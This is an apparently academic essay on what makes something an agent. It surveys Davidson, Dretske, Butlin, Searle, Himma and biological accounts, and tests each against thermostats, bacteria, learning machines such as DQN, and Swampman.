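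Davidson asks exactly what the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? He also thinks that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn. We can find out which of these beliefs a person holds by talking to her, but nothing the dog does seems to show which ones it holds.

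This might show only that we can't describe the dog's belief precisely, but Davidson's main argument is about what it takes to have a belief at all. Suppose he thinks there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, he must notice that what he believed was false, and he can't notice that unless he knows what a belief is. Davidson holds that every believer must understand that it could be mistaken, and so must have the concept of belief.

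He then argues that a creature can get this idea only through communication. When two people respond to the same object and to each other, each can compare her own view of the object with the other's, and so come to think that the object is a certain way regardless of what either of them believes. He admits that he can't prove this step, and says only that he has no idea how else a creature could come to think of truth as objective.

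The weakest part of Davidson's argument is the claim that believers must understand that they can be mistaken. If the dog finds no cat in the oak, it may go and sniff around the maple. We can explain this by saying that its belief changed, without supposing that it has any thoughts about its beliefs. Babies a few months old look longer when a screen lifts and a toy that went behind it has vanished. Davidson could say that they are merely startled, as we might be by a loud noise, but they are reacting to the absence of something.

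Older children are a harder case for Davidson. In a standard test, someone leaves the room and a toy is then moved to a new hiding place. Most three-year-olds wrongly say that the person will look in the new place, which suggests that they don't yet understand that beliefs can be false. But they plainly have beliefs about where toys are, and many can tell you what they are. Davidson could reply that these children have a partial grasp of belief that the test doesn't detect, but he would then need to show that dogs don't have one too.

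One can keep part of Davidson's view without denying that animals act for reasons. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that animals can have reasons even if they lack concepts, although their reasons may be tied to particular contexts. For example, if one monkey has lost to a second, and the second to a third, the first might work out that it should avoid the third, yet be unable to draw the same kind of inference about pieces of fruit. *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* keeps Davidson's conditions for having concepts but allows simpler responses to have another kind of content. If either proposal is right, O'Brien's cat can be an agent, and we need some other reason to exclude the thermostat.

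### What a state means must explain what the system does

Fred Dretske proposed a test for agency in *Machines, plants and animals* (1999). An agent must have thoughts, and must do what it does because of what those thoughts mean, but it doesn't need language. In Dretske's words, "The thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer, *Normativity without Artifice*, 2007).

A belief could cause a movement without its meaning playing any part. Dretske compares this to a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had none. A belief might likewise move the muscles only through its electrical properties. Lockery and Stich illustrate the worry with Fred, who went to the kitchen to get a drink. His legs moved because his muscles contracted, and his muscles contracted because of impulses from his central nervous system.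 Biology then seems to explain everything he did, leaving nothing for his beliefs to explain.

Dretske distinguishes two things to explain about behaviour. When a queen enters a room and a duke stands up, her entrance is the triggering cause, and a neuroscientist could trace the impulses from his eyes to his legs. But we can also ask why seeing the queen makes the duke stand up rather than whistle. Dretske calls the answer the structuring cause. He thinks that when we explain behaviour by giving someone's reasons, we are always looking for a structuring cause.

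*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions using a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system must have a state that correlates with red pellets being in view. The bird must learn to peck when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. At first the bird pecks at all sorts of things. Pecking at red pellets gets it something tasty, so a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred just as often in front of gravel, pecking would have brought no regular reward and the connection wouldn't have formed.

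The connection exists because of what the visual state indicates. Dretske says the state now represents red pellets, or even that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it, and that this belief explains the pecking. It also makes sense to say the bird can be wrong, as when it pecks at a red bead it has mistaken for food.

### Why the thermostat fails

The thermostat meets the condition about correlation, because the curve of its metal strip varies with the temperature. The curve also switches the heater on and off, and the fact that it indicates the temperature helps explain why, since an engineer chose the strip for that reason. But that explanation depends on what the engineer knew and wanted, and the thermostat itself has learned nothing, so by Dretske's test it isn't an agent. Davidson would reach the same conclusion without considering how the strip works, because the thermostat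 has no language and therefore no beliefs.

The same test excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Botanists had written that it does this to attract pollinators. Dretske objects that the plants would change colour whether or not pollinators came. Natural selection gave the plant this response, much as the engineer gave the thermostat its response.

Dennett has asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same one. One answer is that learning lets a system correct its own mistakes. The bird will stop eating the red pellets if they turn bitter, but a thermostat wired backwards will go on heating a hot room until somebody notices. This is a better answer than saying that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. Butlin considers that answer and finds it unsatisfying, and it is also circular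 if we are trying to find out whether they are agents.

However, this argument supports requiring the ability to learn, whereas Dretske requires behaviour to result from past learning. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, an exact copy of a human being. He has the same organs as us, and he laughs if you tickle him. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that his states are about things, as ours are. But although he can learn, he hasn't learned anything yet, so on Dretske's account he isn't acting when he walks around a puddle. Butlin accepts this. A defender could add that Swampman would soon become an agent, because he would start learning at once. Still, it is hard to believe that his second walk around the puddle could be an action if his first wasn't.

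Under Dretske's requirement, a newly hatched turtle crawling toward the sea for the first time isn't acting, but a bee that has learned which colour of flower holds nectar is. O'Brien would not count the bee's behaviour as action because the bee isn't flexible enough.

Learning by reward also seems too simple to explain much of what people do, because they often act for reasons that no reward has ever connected with those actions. Fred might go to the kitchen because he has just read a note saying there is beer in the fridge, though he has never seen such a note before. Dretske could say that Fred is combining things he learned separately, such as how to read and where the kitchen is. But combining them is a large part of what we mean by acting for a reason, and the story about the bird doesn't explain it.

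*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to Dretske's claim that saying a thermostat turned on the furnace because the temperature dropped is like saying a duke stood up because the queen came in. In Dutch, the thermostat's "because" can be translated as *doordat*, which introduces a cause, but not as *aangezien*, which suggests that someone weighed a consideration. The duke's "because" can be translated as *aangezien* but not as *doordat*. This is good evidence that Dutch speakers distinguish reasons from other causes, but it doesn't show that reasons aren't causes, any more than having separate words for murder and accident shows that murders don't cause deaths.

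### Machines that learn

Dretske's conditions are not restricted to animals. Yet Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that intelligence must be a product of learning and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. This is surprising, since his 1988 book mentions learning in artificial neural networks. An engineer may decide how a network learns without deciding what connections it ends up with.

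Dretske's conditions seem too broad. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training, it receives a picture and gives a probability for each category. It then receives the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the connections in its network to make the right answer more likely next time. Eventually, pictures of pandas produce a distinctive pattern of activity, which makes the program answer "panda". Training linked the pattern to this answer because the pattern was correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions. It has a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

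Butlin therefore adds that an agent must learn to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. AlexNet can't do this, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. For the same reason, he excludes language models trained only to predict the next word. He includes systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward.

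One such system is DQN, which learned in 2015 to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It received the picture on the screen and the changes in its score, and nobody told it which moves were correct. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, it kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect. After each move it corrected the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

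Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple game, going left earns 1 point and ends the game. Going right earns nothing but leads to a room where pressing a button earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the program corrects the whole error at once. The first time it presses the button, its estimate for pressing rises to 10. The next time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for going right rises to 9. Its estimate for going left can't rise above 1. From then on it will go right because it can press the button there.

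Suppose we train a second program with DQN's moves as the correct answers, in the way AlexNet was trained. The second program might play exactly as DQN does, but Butlin says it isn't an agent, because its training ignored the consequences of its moves. Someone who judges agency by predictive success would have to treat the two programs alike.

Butlin also says that DQN remains an agent if its engineers switch off its learning after training, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. But DQN then can't correct its mistakes any more than the thermostat can. If we swapped the effects of the left and right buttons, it would keep losing indefinitely. So Butlin can't exclude the thermostat for being unable to correct its mistakes. He has to say that a system's history matters in itself, which the Swampman case makes hard to accept.

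Some thermostats could pass Butlin's test for minimal agency. A thermostat might vary when it starts the heater on winter mornings, and get a higher score the closer the kitchen is to 20 degrees at seven o'clock and the less fuel it has burned. After a few weeks, it starts the heater at half past five when there is frost outside. It does this because of the effects, and it learned to from earlier scores. The goal can be the thermostat's even though an engineer chose the score, just as the bird's goal is its own even though it didn't choose to like the taste of the pellets.

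## Agency as something that requires consciousness

A thermostat that has learned when to start the heater may meet Butlin's conditions for minimal agency, but many people would still deny that it wants the kitchen to be warm. It feels nothing when the kitchen is cold, and nothing when it gets the temperature right. Some philosophers think this is enough to show that it isn't an agent. They argue as follows:

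1. An agent must have intentional states, such as beliefs and desires.
2. Only something that is conscious, or at least could be, has intentional states of its own.
3. So something that can never be conscious is not an agent.

"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious.

The philosopher John Searle, the best-known defender of the second step, applied the conclusion to computers in 2014. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle inferred that they posed no real danger of rising up and killing us. That doesn't follow, because a machine that only behaved as if it wanted us dead could kill us just as well. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* also finds the reassurance weak, but because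 people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires.

Anyone who accepts the standard conception of agency will probably accept the first step. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can read the causal theory as an account of one important kind of agency, which allows for simpler creatures that act without representing anything. Someone who calls a bacterium an agent because it swims toward sugar can therefore agree with everything Searle says about the mind. The argument shows at most that unconscious things can't act intentionally.

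### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle begins his case for the second step with three sentences, which Jafarov (2019) sets side by side in *Intentionality and Perception*. If I have drunk nothing all day and say I am thirsty, I am literally describing a desire. If I say my lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week, I am speaking metaphorically. If I say the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", I am again speaking literally, but the French sentence has this meaning only because French speakers use it that way.

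Searle calls the intentionality of a person's thirst intrinsic, meaning simply that it is real. A French sentence that says someone is thirsty has derived intentionality, and a lawn described as thirsty has none, though it behaves as if it had some. On this classification, the "20" printed on a thermostat's dial has derived intentionality, because people use it to stand for a temperature. The thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold has only as-if intentionality, like the lawn's "thirst".

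Searle sees nothing wrong with as-if descriptions unless people take them literally. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he quotes a pharmacology article that describes the gut as a highly intelligent organ. The article says that the gut senses the amount and chemical composition of its food, adjusts how fast it mixes and moves the food, and has such a developed ability to make decisions that people often call it the "gut brain". Searle doubts that anyone could seriously think the gut decides things the way a person does. He adds that if we ignore the difference, we'll have to ascribe minds to everything. In his example, a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule *s* = ½*gt*² to do so.

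Jafarov thinks the stone is an unfair objection to Dennett, who ascribes beliefs only where physics and design don't give us a better way to predict. The gut is a better example, since describing it as sensing and deciding seems to help us predict what it does. Most of us will agree with Searle that the gut has no beliefs, but we might think so because it can do so few things, or because it hasn't learned to do them in the way Dretske requires. So the example doesn't show that a lack of consciousness is the reason the gut has no beliefs.

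### The connection principle

Searle claims that an unconscious state is about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He calls this the connection principle. It doesn't require us to be conscious of all our beliefs. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country still believes it when she is asleep.

Searle's argument in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) depends on what he calls aspectual shape. Whenever we think about something, we think about it in one way and not in others. A woman who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although the same glass would satisfy either desire. Searle thinks that neither her behaviour nor a description of her neurons purely as neurons can completely settle what makes her desire a desire for water. While she is awake, it is a desire for water because of how things seem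 to her. She can still have the desire while she is asleep, when nothing seems any way to her and there are only the neurons. Searle concludes that her state can then be a desire for water only because her brain is able to produce the conscious desire.

If Searle is right, much of cognitive science rests on a mistake. Psychologists and linguists explain how we see and speak by supposing that the brain follows rules nobody could become aware of. *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory* cites Fodor's remark that discovering such deeply unconscious mental states makes cognitive science fun. Searle says there are no such states. He would replace explanations that rely on them with two other kinds, as biologists have done for plants. A plant's leaves turn toward the sun because of how the growth hormone auxin is distributed in the plant. Plants that turned this way survived better than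 those that didn't, but no plant turns *in order* to survive. The same approach works well for a thermostat.

One can resist the argument by finding something other than consciousness that gives a desire its aspectual shape. One candidate is behaviour, since the woman who wants water would ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O" and a chemist wouldn't. Searle could say that behaviour doesn't settle the matter completely, but Dennett never thought it had to. Fodor would instead say that the woman and the chemist have different symbols in their heads, whether or not either is conscious of anything.

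The other difficulty is what "could become conscious" means. Searle imagined people with a blockage in the brain that stops their desire for water from ever becoming conscious. He accepted that they still want water, because the same brain state produces a conscious desire in the rest of us. The philosopher Ned Block used the same reasoning to argue against him. In many accents of English, "finger" has a hard *g* and "singer" doesn't. Speakers seem to follow a rule that drops the *g* in words formed from a verb ending in "-ng". If they are told that "to bling" is to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", without the *g*. Hardly any of them could state the rule. But suppose other people were in the same brain state as us when they said "singer", and were conscious of the rule each time. By Searle's reasoning, we would be the ones with a blockage, and the rule would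 be in our minds after all.

Searle could reply that a state must be able to become conscious in the person who has it. He would then have to deny that the people with the blockage want water, even if they drink it eagerly.

### Aboutness that comes from experience

Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel have defended a related view called phenomenal intentionality. On this view, the basic way for a state to be about something is through what it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* lists the main alternatives: that consciousness depends on intentionality, or that neither depends on the other.

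The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see your relatives or about having them to stay. If you read it one way and then the other, the words look the same, but something in your experience changes. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality say the change is in what it is like to think each thought.

Horgan and Tienson also ask us to imagine a brain in a vat that has exactly the experiences you have had all your life. When you see an apple on a table, it seems to the brain that there is an apple on a table, and the brain is wrong. An experience can be wrong only if it represents things as being a certain way. So experience seems to be enough for a mental state to be about something, even in a brain that has never encountered an apple.

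This is a good argument, and it is a problem for Dretske's account, since the brain in the vat has no history of learning about real apples. But it shows only that experience is *sufficient* for a state to be about something, and to exclude the thermostat we would need to know that experience is *necessary*.

Horgan, Tienson and Kriegel accept that we have unconscious beliefs, so they have to explain how such beliefs can be about anything. Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state is about something if an ideal interpreter would take it to be. Only the interpreter has to be conscious. This comes surprisingly close to Dennett's view. If an ideal interpreter would accept a description of a thermostat in terms of beliefs, then the thermostat has beliefs too, though only in a secondary sense.

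An example from Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) counts against the reply that agency requires beliefs in the primary sense. Kaitlyn takes her passport when she travels to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country. That belief may never enter her mind while she packs, and on Kriegel's proposal she would then have it only in the secondary sense. But it still helps to explain why she packs her passport, which is plainly an action.

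### Wanting without feeling

Semler argues that belief, desire and intention don't require phenomenal consciousness. The leading theories explain belief in terms of representations, behaviour or causal role, and none of them refers to experience. Intending to raise your arm doesn't seem to have a feeling of its own, though your arm may feel heavy as it goes up.

Desire is harder to separate from consciousness, because wanting something badly often feels like something. Semler's example is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Her wanting it need not feel like anything. She wants the marker in order to share what she knows, and that desire may not feel like anything either. Some philosophers define desire by the pleasure we take in getting what we want, or in expecting to get it. Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be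 the desire, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

These examples show that people can have beliefs and desires without feeling anything in particular. They don't refute Searle, because he only requires that the states could become conscious, and Thea could easily notice that she wants a marker. Semler's argument from theories of belief goes further, since a being with no experiences at all could satisfy any of those theories. Searle would reject the theories for that reason.

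Philosophers examine this disagreement by imagining a zombie, a being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences. A zombie would put its passport in its bag before leaving for Zurich, and would take it out if you said the trip was off. If Searle is right, it would do this without any beliefs about Switzerland. But the explanation we give for Kaitlyn works equally well for the zombie, including the part about the internal state that caused it to pack. It is hard to see what a feeling would add to that explanation. We might learn from surveys whether most people would say that the zombie wants to go to Zurich, but that wouldn't show whether they were right.

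The case that desire requires consciousness is stronger for some desires than for others. If you pull your hand off a hot stove and hold it under the tap, you seem to do so because the burn hurts. A philosophical zombie would do the same without feeling pain, so we couldn't say that it wanted the pain to stop. Consciousness may therefore be necessary for some desires without being necessary for desire in general.

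### Is all intentionality derived?

Dennett rejects the division between intrinsic and derived intentionality. He imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way to live so long is to hibernate in a capsule. You build a robot to carry the capsule about, find energy for it and keep it out of danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet over four hundred years, so you give it the ability to make its own plans. It may have to bargain with robots looking after other sleepers, and it may come to make plans you would never have thought of.

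Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived from yours because it was built to serve your ends, then ours is derived too. According to the biologist Richard Dawkins, natural selection built human beings as "survival machines" for their genes, so our intentionality would derive from our genes. But talk of what genes want is a clear case of as-if intentionality. As Jafarov reports, Dennett then asks how literal intentionality could depend on metaphorical intentionality, and he concludes that we should drop the distinction.

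Jafarov answers that Dennett treats two kinds of derivation as one. The French sentence is about thirst because people use it to talk about thirst, and it would lose that meaning if they all stopped. Our genes helped build our brains, but they don't use our thoughts to mean anything. So our thoughts can exist because of natural selection without getting their meaning from it.

This is a fair reply, but we can say the same about the robot. Once you are asleep in the capsule, nobody is using the robot's internal states to mean anything, yet they still steer it away from cliffs, so they differ from a sentence or the number on a dial. Searle can still say that they are merely as-if because the robot isn't conscious. But he needed to prove that claim, and comparing the robot with a French sentence doesn't help.

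### Acting without awareness

We often seem to do things without being conscious of doing them. Semler mentions drivers, who aren't aware of every touch on the brake or turn of the wheel. When critics raised a similar example in 1990, Searle replied that a driver on "automatic pilot" is paying little attention to the road but is still conscious of it, because he would crash if he were completely unconscious of the traffic.

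Blindsight is harder to explain in this way. Damage to the visual cortex can leave people blind in part of their visual field, but some of them respond correctly to things there that they say they can't see. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied a patient known as D.B., who had lost the left half of his field of view after surgery. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights in the blind area and tell a horizontal line from a vertical one far more often than by chance. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. A later patient, T.N., had lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes. He walked down a cluttered corridor without his stick and didn't hit anything.

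There are reasons for caution about blindsight. Some patients report a vague feeling that something has moved, and some researchers think these patients have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. Patients also make little use of visual information from their blind side unless somebody prompts them. A thirsty patient generally won't reach for a glass of water there, so blindsight is a poor model of acting on a belief.

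More generally, these studies rely on what people can report, and something may be felt without being available for report. In one experiment, people heard different speech in each ear through headphones and attended to only one side. They could say almost nothing about the speech in the other ear, but it affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the ear they attended to. Block asked how anyone could know that they had no experience of understanding the speech they ignored.

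Skilled typing gives better evidence about the control of action. The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had experienced typists copy words while a computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to believe the screen, taking credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. But their fingers slowed down only after real mistakes, so some process other than their conscious beliefs was tracking what their fingers did.

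The typists' experience of what they had done was therefore mistaken. Haggard's *Sense of Agency* (2026) distinguishes the experience of controlling our actions from the facts about who did what. Pacherie's current work makes the same division. She first asks what simpler forms of behaviour must be like to count as agency, then turns to conscious agency. The open questions there include how reliable our experiences of acting are and whether they help to cause what we do. Neither question would make much sense if being an agent simply meant having those experiences.

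These findings are good evidence that consciousness doesn't have to guide every part of an action. But the typists had consciously agreed to copy the words, and T.N. knew he was walking down a corridor. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings can act can still accept that some of what they do is unconscious. Experiments on people can't refute that view, because every participant is a conscious being.

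### Agency and responsibility

Many arguments that machines can't be agents are about whether we could hold them responsible. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), treats agency and responsibility as separate questions. He counts both people and dogs as agents because both perform acts. A tree isn't an agent, because growing leaves is not an act. Dogs can't deliberate about reasons, so they are not rational agents, and nobody thinks they are morally accountable.

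Himma argues that a moral agent needs two capacities, each of which presupposes consciousness. It must choose its acts freely, which a man can't do if he has been injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. It must also know right from wrong, which involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He adds that it makes no sense to praise or punish something that can't feel pride or shame. On this view, a machine could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious.

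The point about pride and shame is plausible if punishment is meant to make the offender feel the wrong he has done, but weaker if it is meant to deter. We fine companies, though they probably can't feel anything, and we don't excuse a swindler because he feels no shame. Semler argues that even a moral agent needs only access consciousness, which lets it use what it knows to reason and decide what to do.

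Even if Himma is right about shame, it doesn't follow that unconscious things can't act. His example of the dog shows that a creature can be an agent without being accountable. Similarly, it may be pointless to blame a robot that feels no shame for opening the wrong door, even though the robot opened it. Himma also describes agents as intentional beings, so he could count a machine as an agent only if it had intentional states. An unconscious machine would fail that condition if intentional states require consciousness, but showing that they do would take an argument like Searle's.

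## Agency as a living thing's pursuit of its own goals

Defenders of the biological view think that agency requires goals that belong to the system itself, but not thought or consciousness. They count a bacterium swimming toward sugar as an agent because it needs sugar to stay alive and swims in a way that tends to find some. It has no language, and few people think it has beliefs or feelings. Nobody gave the bacterium its need for sugar, whereas a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because a person wants it that warm.

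Defenders of this view can accept that people act on their beliefs, and they needn't count everything with a goal as an agent. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) treats agents as a subset of goal-directed systems and distinguishes being directed toward a goal from directing oneself. The difficulty is saying when a goal is the system's own.

### Three conditions

*Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, gives the most detailed answer. They complain that earlier definitions rely on words that need explaining as much as "agent" does. For example, a standard artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which doesn't explain what counts as acting.

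They first require an agent to set its own boundary. We can call the table, pen, lamp and computer in an office a "workplace", but only our interest in them makes them one thing. A clock's parts are fastened together, but what belongs to the clock still depends on our using it to tell the time. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because it continually makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The argument shows that some agents must mark themselves off without an observer's help, but not that all must.

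An agent must also be the source of its interactions with its environment. A gliding bird meets this condition even though it uses the wind's energy and very little of its own, so being the source can't just mean supplying the energy. Statistical measures of what influences what are not enough to identify the source either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent. The diver differs in that she changed her own situation by jumping.

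Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations. If *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment, each affects how the other changes:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

So far the two are on an equal footing. But *F* and *G* also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground under the diver's feet. During some stretch of time, the agent can change one of these conditions, *p*, for itself:

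Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

The diver's muscles do this when she jumps, and gravity then pulls her down. The authors admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a background condition or as another variable. Abel and colleagues argue that every condition of agency depends on such choices.

Finally, an agent must regulate its interactions by a norm that comes from its own organisation. A norm here is a standard that something can fail to meet. The law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet, because the planet can't fail to obey it. A cell can fail to take in enough food, and will then fall apart, so some events are good or bad for the cell whether or not anyone is watching. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it isn't aimed at anything.

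A newborn kitten being warmed by its mother shows why all the conditions must be met at once. The kitten has its own boundary and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is doing the warming.

In the final definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on another process in the network, supports another, and would run down in isolation. The network must also change its exchanges with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. A candle flame comes close, because its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, which keep it burning. But it isn't an agent, because it does nothing different when the wax is running out.

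### The bacterium and the thermostat

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several long filaments. When all their motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a fairly straight line, typically for about a second. Biologists call this a run. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction.

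The cell can't steer toward sugar and picks each direction at random. Its receptors detect how much sugar is around it, and slower chemical changes in the receptors record how much there was a few seconds earlier. If the amount is rising, the motors reverse less often and the run lasts longer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cell can swim only straight toward the sugar or straight away from it, at 20 thousandths of a millimetre a second. If runs toward the sugar last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second, one run each way takes the cell 30 thousandths of a millimetre forward and 20 back, a net gain of five times its own length.

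The bacterium sets its own boundary, because it builds its membrane from what it takes in, and the reactions that build it would stop if the membrane burst. It is the source of its swimming, but not of its movement when a current carries it along. It changes what it will meet next by changing how often its motors reverse, so the rate of reversal is the *p* in the equations. Its standard of success, which nobody else chose, comes from its need for energy to keep repairing itself.

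None of this requires the bacterium to know where the sugar is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own movement through space. It senses only a series of rising and falling concentrations as it crosses what an observer would see as a gradient.

Movement alone wouldn't make something an agent either. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* describes non-living materials that propel themselves, follow gradients and avoid obstacles. Under a microscope, an oil droplet of this kind might be hard to tell from something alive. But if it doesn't rebuild itself, and reaching the top of the gradient doesn't help it persist, it fails the conditions the bacterium meets.

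Of the three conditions, the thermostat comes closest to meeting the requirement that an agent be the source of its interactions. When its contacts close, it changes how it and the room affect each other, much as the diver does by jumping. The room bending the metal strip doesn't rule this out, because the sugar also changes the bacterium's receptors. The thermostat fails the other two conditions. People made its casing and screwed its parts together, and the strip won't decay any sooner if the switch stops working. If the room falls to 5 degrees, the owner is cold, but nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat. If she then turns the dial down to 5, the same temperature counts as a success instead of a failure, though nothing else about the thermostat or the room has changed. Starvation, by contrast, is bad for a bacterium whatever standard anyone sets.

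The same reasoning excludes some of the machines that Butlin counts as minimal agents. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. The thermostat that learned when to start the heater and the program that learned to play Atari games are both such systems, and neither would stop existing if it got a low score.

### Agency without cognition

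Tyler Burge also thinks that philosophers have made agency too intellectual. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and a 2010 book, he argued for a kind of agency that evolved before perception and needs no representations. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge thinks it probably extends to single-celled creatures such as amoebae and paramecia. Behaviour is action in this primitive sense if it serves a function, the whole organism does it, and it comes from the organism's "central behavioral capacities". A paramecium swimming by beating the tiny hairs on its surface would qualify, but digestion would not, because it happens in only part of an animal.

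Pollon objects that nobody can tell what "central" means here. In a dog, it might refer to the brain and spinal cord, but a paramecium has neither. Pollon considers the cell's nucleus, but finds that it doesn't work either. He concludes that Burge's account is vague enough to fit any theory of action, and that no discovery about organisms could refute it. The demand that the account be refutable seems too strict, since a definition of agency isn't a prediction. But Burge does need to separate actions from other behaviour, and he relies on the word "central" to do so.

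Pollon suggests that an organism acts when it moves itself toward the best overall place to be, given needs that often compete. The water flea *Daphnia* comes up at night to feed near the surface and sinks during the day, when fish could see it. We can check whether an organism moves this way without first deciding what its central capacities are. However, a robot vacuum cleaner that balances the dirt in the next room against its distance from the charger does much the same. Pollon excludes it by counting only biological needs, which brings back the question of why those needs should matter.

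In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) rejects the assumption, which he calls Cartesian, that agency presupposes cognition. Anyone who accepts it has to say either that bacteria are mere automata or that they think. Fulda argues that bacteria adapt too well to be mere machines but lack a thinker's open-ended ability to respond to reasons. He proposes that agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities that surroundings offer a particular creature. A pond with more sugar at one end affords feeding to a bacterium, and a chair affords sitting to a person but not to a fish. On this account, agency comes in degrees, from bacteria to humans.

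Fulda's account is looser than Barandiaran and colleagues'. In *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency* (2013), an earlier conference abstract, he denied that being an agent has necessary and sufficient conditions. His caution about bacterial thought has support from Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, who argue that equating cognition with flexible adaptation obscures important differences between organisms. But whether bacteria are too adaptive to be machines depends on which machines they are compared with. A bacterium adapts better than a wall thermostat, but a program that can learn Atari games adapts in ways that no bacterium can, so adaptability alone won't separate living things from machines. Fulda also needs his claim that natural agents have biological goals.

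### Whose goals are they?

Suppose engineers build a robot boat that finds oil leaks by the bacterium's method. It keeps going while the concentration of oil rises and turns in a random direction when the concentration falls. The engineers chose its goal, but that goal guides the boat just as effectively as the need for sugar guides the bacterium. Almost the same explanation would account for both paths through the water.

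Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the boat is disqualified because it has no norms of its own, not because it was designed. They hold that being alive is enough for agency but isn't necessary, and they look forward to artificial systems that meet their conditions. A cell that chemists made from scratch would have its own norms if it had to feed itself or fall apart. The boat has none, because finding oil does nothing to keep it in existence. Even if it burned the oil as fuel, it could run dry, float for a year and work again when somebody filled the tank, whereas a bacterium that starves for long enough breaks down.

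This difference is real, but it's hard to see why it should determine which of them acts. It does determine who sets the standard of failure. If the boat ignores a small leak, we have to ask its engineers whether it has failed, but there is nobody to ask about the bacterium.

A sceptic might say that calling a goal the bacterium's "own" only describes the goal's history. Evolution shaped the bacterium's receptors and engineers shaped the boat's sensors, so unless natural selection is itself an agent, the only difference is that the boat had a designer. Defenders of this account reply that norms depend on how a system is organised now, wherever it came from. Their account handles Swampman, the accidental copy of a human being, better than Dretske's theory does. Swampman has to breathe and eat, so he can already be an agent when he first walks around a puddle.

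However, history is harder to leave out when an organism pursues something useless to it. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* unable to use the sugar galactose still swam toward it. This does nothing to maintain the mutant, so the definition implies that the mutant isn't acting, while a normal bacterium making the same movements is. It seems more natural to say that both are looking for food and the mutant has made a mistake. The obvious reason to call it a mistake is that galactose fed the mutant's ancestors, which is a fact about its history.

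A defender could answer that the mutant needs food it can use now, and that swimming toward galactose doesn't meet this need. The definition would then have to depend on whether the cell's way of swimming generally helps to maintain it, even if this particular swim doesn't. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid the case by choosing a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to classify useful behaviour, such as a reflex, that works independently of the rest of the organism.

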